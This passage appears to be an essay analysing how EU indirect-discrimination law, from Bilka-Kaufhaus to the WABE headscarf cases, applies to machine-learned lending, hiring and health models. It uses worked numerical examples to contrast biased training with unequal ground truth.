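# Justifying indirectly discriminatory algorithmic decisions under EU law

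## Indirect discrimination in EU law and how a machine-learned decision comes under it

Under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an organisation applies a seemingly neutral rule that disadvantages people of one sex, ethnic origin, religion or similar group more than others, and the organisation cannot justify it. The textbook case is a pension scheme that excludes part-time staff, most of whom are women. Employers, lenders and public authorities now make many selections using machine-learned models trained on past cases. Such a model can reject more women than men, or more members of an ethnic minority than other people, even if the data include neither sex nor ethnicity.

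The organisation may keep the practice if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Lawyers call this defence objective justification. It is an open question whether the cause of a disparity affects how hard the disparity is to justify. The cause may be a fault in how the organisation trained its model, or a real difference between the groups in the quality that the decision depends on.

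### The four directives

A directive binds the member states to a result and leaves them to write the national law that achieves it. Four directives matter here. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2000) forbids discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2000) forbids it on grounds of religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2004) covers sex discrimination in goods and services, and *Directive 2006/54/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2006) covers it in employment. Each of these characteristics is called a protected ground.

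All four directives define indirect discrimination in nearly the same words. It occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of the protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with other people. Such a measure is lawful if a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means of achieving that aim are "appropriate and necessary". For disability, Directive 2000/78 adds a second exception, for employers whom national law obliges to remove the disadvantage by adapting the workplace.

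The directives reach different parts of life:

| Field | Sex | Racial or ethnic origin | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work: hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal, vocational training | 2006/54 | 2000/43 | 2000/78 |
| Goods and services offered to the public, such as loans | 2004/113 | 2000/43 | None |
| Education | None | 2000/43 | None |
| State social security | None of the four (Directive 79/7 applies) | 2000/43 | None |

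The directives therefore cover an employer's hiring model on all six grounds, but a bank's lending model on only two. A bank whose model turns away older or disabled applicants does not breach these directives, though it may well breach national law. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues (2024), in *Non-discrimination law in Europe*, point out that member states may add grounds and fields, and that many have; French law, for instance, protects economically vulnerable people. Both directives of 2000 exclude differences of treatment based on nationality, which is a notable gap.

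### Bilka-Kaufhaus and the justification test

The test for justification is older than any of these directives. Bilka-Kaufhaus, a department store chain in West Germany, admitted part-time staff to its pension scheme only if they had worked full-time for at least fifteen years out of twenty. Karin Weber von Hartz, a sales assistant who had switched to part-time work in 1972, fell short of the fifteen years and sued under Article 119 of the EEC Treaty, which guaranteed men and women equal pay. The German Federal Labour Court referred the case to the European Court of Justice, which interprets EU law and leaves the national court to apply it.

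Darmon (1985) set out each side's arguments in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon*, the independent advice that the judges received before ruling. Bilka argued that it had needed to favour full-time staff, whatever their sex, because shop workers had been scarce and few people wanted to work late afternoons and Saturdays. The United Kingdom, which intervened, went further, arguing that Article 119 should apply only where the employer intended to discriminate, and that judges should not take the employer's place when they assess business policy. The claimant argued that the make-up of the workforce was enough to prove discrimination.

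In *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986), the European Court of Justice held that an employer infringes Article 119 by excluding part-time staff from its pension scheme if the exclusion affects far more women than men, unless the employer can show that factors unrelated to sex discrimination justify it. The German court had to check that the measure met a real need of the business, was appropriate for reaching the employer's objective, and was necessary for that purpose. The employer's intention played no part. According to the third official headnote of the German text, *Urteil des EuGH vom 13.5.1986* (1986), an employer need not design its pension scheme to make up for the special difficulties of workers with family duties. In other words, employers have no general duty to repair disadvantages that begin outside the firm. This limit will matter for machine-learned models, which often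 pick up such disadvantages.

Courts now apply the test in steps, starting with whether the aim is legitimate. Tobler (2022), in *Indirect discrimination under Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78*, a study for the European Commission, notes that the list of acceptable aims is open but that the Court's recent judgments insist on a genuine need, which is close to what Bilka had to show. Courts then ask whether the means are appropriate and necessary. The means are appropriate if they can achieve the aim and the organisation applies them to it consistently. They are necessary if no equally effective measure would disadvantage the group less. The Court sometimes adds a last step, weighing, in which it asks whether the harm is out of proportion to the aim. Tobler describes this step as rare, and the directives do not mention it. She also finds that the Court readily accepts most aims, and that organisations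 find it considerably harder to justify the means.

### From past cases to a score

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, uses the spam filter to explain machine learning. People label old e-mails as spam or not spam. Software then finds what correlates with each label, such as phrases about weight-loss pills or certain sending addresses, without anyone specifying what spam looks like. This set of correlations is the model.

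A lender can do the same with its old loans. The quantity that it wants to predict, say default within two years, is the target. The recorded outcome of each old loan, default or no default, is the label. The facts about each borrower that the software may use are the features. Training is a search for the weights on those features that make the model's predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. In one common type of model, logistic regression, the result might be this (the numbers are invented):

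z = −2 + 0.8 × (missed payments in the past year) − 0.1 × (years in current job)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant with one missed payment and four years in the same job gets z = −1.6 and a predicted risk of about 17%. An applicant with one missed payment who has just started a new job gets z = −1.2 and about 23%. The lender turns these scores into decisions by setting a threshold. If it refuses everyone above 20%, only the first applicant gets the loan; if it refuses everyone above 25%, both do.

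Larger models replace the short sum with a calculation over millions or billions of weights, but somebody still has to choose the cutoff. Some hiring tools depart further from this pattern. *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Parviainen, 2024) contrasts a CV screener built from an employer's data on job performance with one built on a general language model such as GPT-4. Its makers trained the language model on vast amounts of text whose contents and origins outsiders do not know, and the model can give different outputs for the same input.

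A label can also be wrong. If a payment failed because of the bank's own error and the bank recorded a default, the label misstates the ground truth, which is the real value of the quality that matters for the decision. Developers usually report measured accuracy, which is how often the model agrees with the labels, so this figure does not account for errors in the labels.

### The model as a "provision, criterion or practice"

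The lender's formula does not use sex, but it does use years in the current job. People who have recently returned to work after raising children have spent little time in their current job, and most of them are women. The years-in-job feature can therefore disadvantage women, much as the part-time rule did at Bilka.

The phrase "provision, criterion or practice" can cover the feature and its weight, the threshold, or the whole routine of scoring applicants and refusing those above the threshold. The claimant's choice among them determines what the lender has to justify. If she challenges the feature, the lender must explain why it counts years in the job, whereas a challenge to the threshold requires it to explain why the threshold is 20% rather than 25%. A claimant who has seen only a letter of refusal will usually have to challenge the whole routine.

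Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. With the threshold at 20%, the lender accepts 750 men and 600 women; at 25%, it accepts 800 men and 720 women. Raising the threshold narrows the gap in acceptance rates from 15 percentage points to 8, even though the model is the same. The lender therefore has to justify its choice of threshold as well as the model.

Having a person make the final decision changes little. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that staff may simply follow a computer's recommendation, either because they trust it or because they want to reduce their own responsibility. If loan officers nearly always accept the computer's score, the practice consists of both the score and their habit of accepting it.

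### What counts as a particular disadvantage

In *Bilka* the Court referred to a measure that affected a far greater number of women than men. The directives cover a practice that *would* put a group at a disadvantage, so a claimant can rely on a potential effect as well as a measured one. A recital of Directive 2000/43 leaves the assessment of the facts to national courts and allows national rules to admit any kind of evidence, including statistics.

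EU law sets no fixed percentage. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a case on protection against unfair dismissal, the Court compared the share of men who met a qualifying condition, 77.4%, with the share of women, 68.9%. It thought the gap was not considerable on the face of it, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. By that standard, the lender with the 20% threshold has a problem and the lender with the 25% threshold may not. But *Seymour-Smith* came before the present definition. In *CHEZ* (2015), a case about ethnic origin, the Court held that "particular" disadvantage means that the practice disadvantages people of the protected group in particular, and that the disadvantage need not be serious or especially significant.

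The word "particular" has also narrowed the law. Tobler notes that for ethnic origin and religion, the Court has required a disadvantage to a particular ethnic group or faith. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish finance company demanded extra identity documents from customers born outside the EU and the neighbouring free-trade countries. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, because a foreign country of birth does not point to any one ethnic origin. A lender whose model gives lower scores to everyone born abroad could cite that judgment, but its position would be weaker if most of the people it refused were of, say, Turkish origin.

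An organisation can be liable for indirect discrimination even if it, or its AI system, discriminated by accident, as Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues stress. Once the claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the organisation, and the dispute turns to whether the decision was justified.

### Why it matters whether the discrimination is direct

This broad form of justification is generally available only for indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of sex, ethnic origin or another protected ground. Kelly-Lyth (2025) writes in *Algorithmic discrimination*, a set of training slides by a barrister, that indirect discrimination can be justified as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim, while direct discrimination can be justified only where the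 job genuinely requires the characteristic, as when a director casts an actor. The directives contain a few further exceptions. The broadest is for age, since Directive 2000/78 allows member states to permit even direct differences of treatment if they pursue a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

In insurance, an accurate prediction does little to justify direct discrimination. Directive 2004/113 forbids differences in premiums that result from using sex as a factor in new contracts. It originally let member states make an exception where accurate actuarial data showed sex to be a determining factor in the risk, but the Court struck down that exception in *Test-Achats* (2011). An insurer therefore may not charge young men more for car insurance because they are men, even though they have more accidents than young women.

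A developer who uses sex or ethnicity as a model input and lets it lower people's scores therefore faces serious legal difficulty. Few developers do this, and the contested cases involve a proxy, a feature that correlates with a protected ground and can stand in for it.

### When a proxy amounts to the protected ground itself

A neutral criterion can still discriminate directly if it is, in the Court's phrase, "inextricably linked" to a protected ground. Pregnancy is the oldest example. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court held that an employer who refuses to hire a woman because she is pregnant discriminates directly, since only women can be pregnant. The Court extended the idea in *Hay* (2013), where a French bank's collective agreement gave extra leave and a bonus to employees who married, but not to those who entered a civil partnership. Opposite-sex couples could also enter civil partnerships,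 so the rule disadvantaged some heterosexual employees too. The Court still found direct discrimination, because same-sex couples could not marry at the time and so could not meet the condition. In *Szpital Kliniczny* (2021), about a Polish hospital's allowance for disabled staff, the Court accepted that a rule can discriminate directly even if it excludes only part of the protected group.

In *Bedi* (2018), by contrast, the Court saw no inseparable link between disability and the disputed rule, which depended on entitlement to an early pension. Some people without disabilities also had that entitlement. In *WABE and Müller* (2021), the Court held that a ban on all visible signs of belief at work is not directly discriminatory, whereas a ban on large, conspicuous signs can be. Parviainen calls this case law somewhat inconsistent, and that seems right.

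Most scholars have treated algorithmic discrimination as indirect. Indirect discrimination depends on effects, so a claimant need not show what happened inside the model, and a loose correlation is enough to start a case. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth challenged this approach in 2023. Drawing mostly on British cases, they argued that a perfect proxy makes a model inherently discriminatory, and that discrimination can also be direct where the protected ground played a part in the mental or machine process behind the decision, consciously or not. The law already covers unconscious bias in human recruiters, which gives some support to the comparison between mental and machine processes. Their approach would also help claimants in practice, because a rejected applicant who proves direct discrimination does not have to contest the employer's justification.

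It is difficult to say how close the link between a proxy and a protected ground must be. Nobody in the debate argues that correlation alone is enough. Income correlates with sex in every member state, so that rule would stop a lender from using income at all, however well it predicted repayment. Binns and his co-authors speak of a sufficient degree of correspondence between proxy and ground. Hilde Weerts and colleagues want the two to be at least highly associated, and possibly related by strict necessity. Machine-learned proxies seldom meet the standard of strict necessity. As Parviainen notes, a screener that rejects every CV containing the word "maternity" would reject a man who once worked on a maternity ward but not the mothers who don't use the word.

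Parviainen tests the doctrine on a real CV screener. An audit found that the screener treated the name Jared and having played lacrosse at high school as the two features most indicative of good performance. She thinks the name is inextricably linked to sex because it shuts out practically all women, but that lacrosse probably is not, because some women play it. Her conclusion about the name is open to doubt, because the name shuts out nearly all men too, and by her own estimate women make up only slightly more than half of those it disadvantages. The result could therefore depend on whether a court looks at the people who benefit, who are all men, or at the people who are disadvantaged, who are split almost evenly between the sexes. Parviainen suggests it could be enough that close to 100% of those disadvantaged are women, or that close to 100% of all women are shut out, but the Court has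 not settled the point.

Her example treats the name as a screening rule, but in most models a feature only adds or subtracts points. A woman who cannot get the points for being called Jared may make them up on other features, so the defendant will say that the name excludes nobody. That reply seems weak to me, because a model that deducted points for being a woman would discriminate directly even if many women still got the job.

 

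*CHEZ* provides another route to a finding of direct discrimination. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district, where it alleged tampering and illegal connections. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained the practice for reasons relating to ethnic origin, and left that finding to the national court. Lawyers can use this approach when a model is too complex for anyone to identify its proxies and establish an inextricable link. Since a model has no reasons, the relevant ones are probably the organisation's reasons for adopting or keeping it. An employer that discovers that its screening model tracks ethnicity, and keeps it because of that, fits the wording of *CHEZ* well. If the employer instead keeps the model because it predicts performance, it has a stronger argument that any discrimination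 is indirect, though it must still justify what the model does.

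## Two sources of a disparity: biased training and unequal ground truth

*Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018), law professor Philipp Hacker's article on algorithmic discrimination under EU law, distinguishes disparities caused by faulty training from those caused by real differences between groups. Hacker expects organisations to find the first kind hard to justify and the second easier.

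In *From Algorithmic Discrimination to Algorithmic Fairness*, a blog summary of the article, Hacker contrasted biased training data with "proxy discrimination", in which a correctly trained model relies on features that truly predict the outcome but also correlate with a protected ground. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike 2020) later used the terms "biased training" and "unequal ground truth". The newer terms are clearer, because a proxy can produce a disparity in either situation. For example, a model may give lower scores to people who are new in their jobs because the bank recorded their payments wrongly, or because they actually default more often.

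Hacker (2022), in *Discrimination and AI*, a set of slides for a legal training workshop, divided both sources further:

| Source | Form it takes | Hacker's example |
|---|---|---|
| Biased training | Incorrect labels | Amazon's recruitment tool |
| Biased training | Unrepresentative sample | Face recognition |
| Biased training | Badly chosen features or target | A US health algorithm |
| Unequal ground truth | Unequal distribution of scores | Car insurance |
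| Unequal ground truth | Unequal distribution of errors | COMPAS, a US score for the risk of reoffending |

### How training goes wrong

Labels often record past decisions. Hacker describes a British medical school whose selection software learned from previously successful candidates. For social and historical reasons, these were mainly white men, and the software went on to favour them. Its labels showed whom the school had chosen, not who would make a good doctor. Hacker and colleagues also mention that Amazon discarded its recruitment tool because the tool persistently discriminated against women.

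Some labels record facts, such as whether a borrower paid on time, while others record opinions, such as a job reference or an online rating. Opinions can carry prejudice into the data, as von Ungern-Sternberg (2022) points out in *Discriminatory AI and the Law*. She cites research that found prejudice in the marking of law exams and in evaluations of teachers.

A sample can misrepresent a group by including too few of its members. Suppose a training set holds 9,500 people from one group and 500 from another. A model that is right about everyone in the large group and wrong about a fifth of the small one is still 99% accurate overall, so fixing those errors during training would improve accuracy by only one percentage point. A sample can also misrepresent a group by including too many of its members. If police stop mostly people of colour, they will detect more offences among them, and a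 model trained on the results will overstate the link between ethnicity and crime.

Von Ungern-Sternberg also notes that lenders have a sampling problem, because a bank learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. If it used to refuse most applicants from one district, it has few repayment records from there, and its data don't show which of the rejected applicants would have repaid. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, add the example of a bank whose training data are out of date or come from another country.

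A model can only tell people apart by the features it has. A lender that uses addresses but not income or spending will treat everyone in a poor district as a bad risk, including residents who earn well. A feature can also be irrelevant. Sargeant and Magnusson discuss hair length, which correlates strongly with sex in many cultures but is unlikely to affect whether anyone repays a loan.

A badly chosen target is harder to notice than a wrong label. An audit of a bank's books could find a default recorded by mistake, but it may find no errors if the model was trained to predict the wrong quantity.

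These headings overlap. Hacker puts Amazon's tool under incorrect labels, whereas von Ungern-Sternberg treats recruitment data with few examples of successful women as a sampling problem. The overlap matters little because all of these are faults in building the model. The distinction between these faults and unequal ground truth matters more, and it is easiest to see with numbers.

### One approval gap with two explanations

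Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B and, unrealistically, its records contain an outcome for each applicant.

In case 1, each group has 800 people who would repay, but the lender has wrongly recorded 100 of those in group B as defaulters, perhaps because the payment system failed at branches that mostly serve that group. In case 2, the records are right, and 800 people in group A but only 700 in group B would repay.

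A model that matches the lender's records perfectly would approve 800 people in A and 700 in B in both cases.

| | Group A, both cases | Group B, case 1 (wrong records) | Group B, case 2 (real difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as repaying | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| Approved | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| Measured accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Would really repay | 800 | 800 | 700 |
| Sound borrowers refused | 0 | 100 | 0 |
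| True accuracy | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The lender can see the top three rows, which are the same for B in both cases. The bottom three depend on the ground truth. In case 1 only, the lender refuses 100 people who would have repaid, and it cannot detect this from its measured accuracy.

Suppose the lender now wants to approve 800 people in each group. In case 1 it can correct the 100 false records and retrain the model. It then approves 100 more sound borrowers, and true accuracy in B rises from 90% to 100%. In case 2 it has already approved every sound borrower in B, so to reach 800 it must lend to 100 people who will default, which cuts accuracy in B from 100% to 90%. It could instead equalise at 700 by refusing 100 sound borrowers in A, but accuracy in A would fall by the same amount. Hacker states the general rule that removing bias from training data usually makes predictions more accurate,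 and removing proxy discrimination makes them less so.

In case 1, equal approval improves accuracy only if most of the additional borrowers are sound. Of the 300 people whom the lender refused in B, 100 are sound. If it approved 100 of the 300 at random, about 33 would be sound and 67 would default, and true accuracy in B would fall to about 87%. The lender therefore needs better information to identify the sound borrowers.

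Testing the correction against the old records can also mislead. In case 1, the corrected model appears to make 100 mistakes in B, so its measured accuracy drops from 100% to 90%. Lending to 100 more people in case 2 produces the same drop. A developer who has only the old records will conclude in both cases that making the model fairer reduces its accuracy, which is wrong in case 1.

Sargeant and Magnusson offer a formal version of the distinction. They work with UK law, which they describe as broadly the same as EU law on discrimination. For each person i they define the estimation error as

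εᵢ = p̂ᵢ − pᵢ

Here p̂ᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to an outcome, such as default, and pᵢ is the true probability given the person's true features. In case 1 the model predicts default for 30% of group B when the true figure is 20%, so the average error is 10 percentage points in B and zero in A. In case 2 the average error is zero in both groups. Sargeant and Magnusson propose that the average error be the same for every protected group among people with the same legitimate features. They hold the modeller responsible for uncertainty from estimation, but not for the randomness that remains even when the model's probabilities are correct.

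As they acknowledge, nobody observes the true probability. Their definition describes what a court would want to know, but a lender cannot calculate it from its own records. A disparity in practice may also have both sources. If 750 people in B would repay but the lender had recorded only 700 of them correctly, half of the gap with A would come from the recording error and half from a real difference in repayment.

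### Unequal scores and unequal errors

When the groups really differ, an accurate model gives them different scores. Men cause more road accidents than women on average, so a good model of accident risk will score men as riskier even if it does not use sex as an input. In another example, from Hacker's blog post, people who live far from work might perform worse in a job, and the applicants who live far away might mostly belong to an ethnic minority. A model that correctly linked distance to performance would then still reject minority applicants at a higher rate.

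However, a real difference between averages does not excuse a crude model. Von Ungern-Sternberg also writes about car insurance, but as an example of poorly selected features. She expects an aggressive or defensive driving style to correlate much more strongly with accidents than age or sex does. A careful young man who pays a high premium may have good reason to complain that the model leaves out driving style.

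Errors are less intuitive. One might expect a model that is equally reliable for both groups to make mistakes equally often in both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why it generally cannot if the groups differ in how common the predicted outcome is. Her equation is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For a lender that refuses everyone whom its model flags as a likely defaulter, the symbols mean the following:

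- p is the base rate, the share of the group that would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of sound borrowers whom the lender refuses.

Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups, and that 20% of A and 30% of B would default. Of 1,000 applicants in A, 200 would default, and the lender refuses 60% of them, or 120. Since only 60% of its refusals are correct, it refuses 200 people in all. The other 80 are among the 800 applicants who would repay, so the false-positive rate is 10%.

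B has 300 defaulters, and the lender refuses 180 of them. By the same reasoning, it refuses 300 people in all, including 120 sound borrowers. But B has only 700 sound borrowers, so the false-positive rate is about 17%.

As in case 2, the lender approves 800 people in A and 700 in B, but its model is now imperfect, and a sound borrower is 1.7 times as likely to be refused in B as in A. Every label is correct, and the gap follows from the base rates, because p/(1 − p) is 0.25 in A and about 0.43 in B. The gap would disappear only if the model never refused a sound borrower, since PPV would then be 1 and the right-hand side of the equation would be zero.

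The lender can choose which measure differs between the groups. To lower B's false-positive rate to 10% without changing PPV, it would have to raise B's false-negative rate from 40% to 65%, and so approve 195 of B's 300 defaulters instead of 120. Or it could equalise both error rates and let PPV differ. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 40% in both groups, 72% of the people refused in B would be real defaulters, but only 60% of those refused in A. Applicants in A could then object that the lender refuses them on weaker evidence. Chouldechova thinks that unequal predictive values may be the best choice in some settings.

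### The dispute over COMPAS

Chouldechova wrote in response to a public argument about COMPAS, which scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score was equally reliable for both groups.

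Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. If the positive predictive value and the false-negative rate were the same for both groups, that difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The false-negative rate was in fact lower for Black defendants, which widened the gap. Differences in criminal history did not fully explain it. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a high-risk score among defendants who did not reoffend were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

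In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026), the philosopher Wilfried Hinsch argues that a model is not unfair if its false-positive rates differ only because the base rates do. In his view, equal predictive values are the only formal test of a fair procedure. A false-positive rate measures errors among people known to be sound borrowers, but a lender does not know who they are when it decides. It knows only whom the model has flagged, and in the example above, 40% of the flagged people in each group are sound borrowers.

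This is convincing from the lender's point of view. An applicant who knows that she will repay has a different view, since her risk of refusal is 17% in B and would be 10% in A. Hinsch answers this kind of objection by saying that decision-makers cannot always be bound by what people know about themselves, and that a bank may be better than its customers at predicting whether they will repay. He does accept that unequal error rates raise a question of distributive justice, separate from whether the procedure is fair.

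Hinsch acknowledges that his test also relies on good data. In case 1, the lender's records give a PPV of 100% in both groups. The true figure in B is 67%, because 100 of the 300 people refused in that group are sound. The model would therefore appear to pass Hinsch's test on the lender's records, although it actually fails.

The same problem affects COMPAS. Chouldechova warns that the data show recorded reoffending, not actual reoffending. In the national statistics she cites, police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many offenders never appear in the records. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, part of the gap between 51% and 39% is due to policing. Hacker lists COMPAS under unequal ground truth, but some of its disparity may come from biased training, and we cannot tell how much from the Broward County data.

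### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Researchers rarely have access to the inputs, predictions and target of a commercial model. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had all three for a model that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

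Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. An algorithm that did not use race gave each patient a risk score. The hospital's system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration. The researchers compared the scores with how ill the patients were in the following year and how much their care cost that year.

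At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above this threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

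They found hardly any bias on costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict cost, and it did so well for both groups. But they had used spending to stand for need, and the hospital spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

To test whether the choice of target caused the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at predicting spending, with its highest-risk group accounting for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. The models otherwise performed about equally well, which is strong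 evidence that the choice of target produced much of the disparity.

Human review did little to correct the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the sickest patients at each score would have produced 26.9%.

Hacker uses this as an example of a badly chosen target, which fits if the programme exists to help the sickest patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme also aimed partly to reduce costs, and that predicting costs was a reasonable choice and standard in the industry. If saving money were the only aim, cost would be the ground truth, and the lower scores of Black patients would reflect a real difference in cost. Identifying the source of a disparity therefore requires deciding which quality the decision should depend on, as well as examining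 the data.

### When past discrimination made the difference real

Obermeyer and colleagues point to several causes of the lower spending on Black patients: poverty, which makes it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. The spending figures were accurate, but discrimination had probably helped produce them.

Credit works in a similar way. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus consider a lender that wants to treat disabled applicants equally, in a 2020 essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. If employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer of them find work, and some default on loans that they could have repaid from a salary. The lender's records of these defaults would be correct.

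Suppose that in case 2 of the lender example, employers have turned away many people in B because of their ethnic origin, and that 100 of B's 300 defaulters would have repaid if they had got those jobs. Every label is still right, the model is still 100% accurate, and approving 800 people in B still means 100 additional defaults. Under Hacker's classification, this is unequal ground truth, because what matters is whether the borrower would actually repay.

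Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell use "bias" more broadly in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. They start from the view that training data unavoidably contain the inequalities of the society they come from, and that models will reproduce those inequalities unless somebody intervenes. On that view, even an accurate record of an unjust situation is part of the problem. Hacker's classification separates such records from inaccurate ones, which makes it easier to tell when better data would help and when, as with the 100 people in B, they would not.

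Kusner and Loftus suggest building a causal model, which represents how one thing brings about another, and using it to estimate what repayment would have been without the discrimination. They acknowledge that this is difficult because many causal models can fit the same data, so the modeller has to rely on experiments, expert knowledge and stated assumptions. Even if the estimate were correct, the 100 people would still lack the salaries to repay. If the lender approved them based on the jobs they should have had, it would bear a loss that the employers had caused.

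A lender that caused the difference itself is harder to sympathise with. Suppose it used to charge people in B higher interest than people in A with the same finances. Higher instalments are harder to pay, so more people in B defaulted, and the lender recorded those defaults correctly. If it now offers everyone the same rate, its old records overstate how often people in B would default on the new loans. This is biased training, because the sample comes from loans on worse terms. If it keeps charging B more, its predictions may be accurate, and the disparity would count as unequal ground truth under this classification even though the lender's pricing caused it.

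## Legitimate aim: what the decision-maker may seek to predict

The purpose of the care programme determined whether the American health algorithm had the wrong target. A court applying EU law starts with a similar question about purpose when it asks whether an organisation had a legitimate aim.

### An open list

The directives do not list the aims that can justify indirect discrimination or restrict employers to aims of a particular kind. By contrast, member states may permit direct age discrimination only for aims connected with employment policy, the labour market or vocational training. In *Prigge* (2011), a case against Lufthansa, the Court held that air safety was not such an aim and had to come under a different exception.

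According to Tobler, the Court has accepted aims such as reducing absence from work, encouraging employers to recruit disabled people, balancing the numbers of older and younger staff, and preventing electricity theft. Some of these aims came from governments, which have broad discretion over social and employment policy because the EU plays only a supporting role there. A private bank has no obvious claim to the same discretion.

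### Saving public money

A public authority cannot justify indirect discrimination merely by showing that it saves money. In *Nikoloudi* (2005), the Court held that budgetary considerations may influence a state's social policy but are not themselves an aim of that policy. Tobler notes that this holds even in an acute economic crisis.

A welfare office that uses a model to choose which claimants to investigate therefore needs a better reason than the money it recovers. It could cite the policy aim of paying benefits only to people who are entitled to them, but what the model predicts should then match that aim. If the office trains the model to predict the amount recovered per investigation, a family that receives €2,000 a month and fills in a form wrongly may rank above a deliberate fraudster who receives €300. The office would then be pursuing large repayments, an aim that is hard to distinguish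 from saving money.

### An aim unrelated to the protected ground

The aim must also be unrelated to the protected ground. As Tobler puts it, an organisation cannot rely on the very fact that causes the disparity. For example, an employer cannot defend a hiring model by saying that it wants staff who will not become pregnant.

The employer could reach the same result less obviously by training the model to predict days of absence in the first two years. The Court accepted reducing absence as a legitimate aim in *Ruiz Conejero* (2018), a case about disability. But if the employer's records count maternity leave as absence, the model will learn to predict more absence for women who are likely to have children, which will count against them. The employer would have to remove maternity leave from the training labels before it could claim that its aim was unrelated to sex.

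### The headscarf cases and genuine need

The requirement of a genuine need comes from cases about religious dress. Samira Achbita worked for G4S Secure Solutions, which supplied reception services to public and private clients. The company forbade staff to wear visible signs of their political, philosophical or religious beliefs, and dismissed her for wearing an Islamic headscarf. A Belgian court asked the Court of Justice whether this was discrimination.

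*CJEU Case C-157/15 / Judgment* (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2017) reproduces the ruling. The Court found no direct discrimination, because the rule covered every kind of belief, but held that the rule could still discriminate indirectly. It readily accepted that an employer's wish to appear neutral to customers is a legitimate aim in principle, notably if the employer applies the rule only to staff who meet customers. It linked this wish to the freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The Belgian court had to decide whether the means were appropriate and necessary.

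After *Achbita*, an employer's wish alone could seemingly count as a legitimate aim. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) notes that scholars criticised the judgment as too friendly to business.

Four years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union tightened its approach in *IX v WABE eV and MH Müller Handels GmbH v MJ* (2021), which decided two German cases together. WABE ran day-care centres. IX, one of its special needs carers, began wearing an Islamic headscarf in 2016. In March 2018, while she was on parental leave, WABE banned staff from wearing any visible sign of political, philosophical or religious belief in front of children, parents and third parties. It exempted most head-office staff, who met neither children nor parents. When IX came back in June and kept her headscarf on, WABE suspended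 her and gave her two warnings. It also made a colleague remove a cross necklace. IX sued to have the warnings taken off her file.

Müller, a chain of drugstores, had employed MJ as a sales assistant and cashier since 2002. In July 2016 it told her to come to work without large, conspicuous signs of belief, which ruled out the headscarf she had worn since 2014. The company said it wanted to prevent conflicts between employees, which had occurred several times before.

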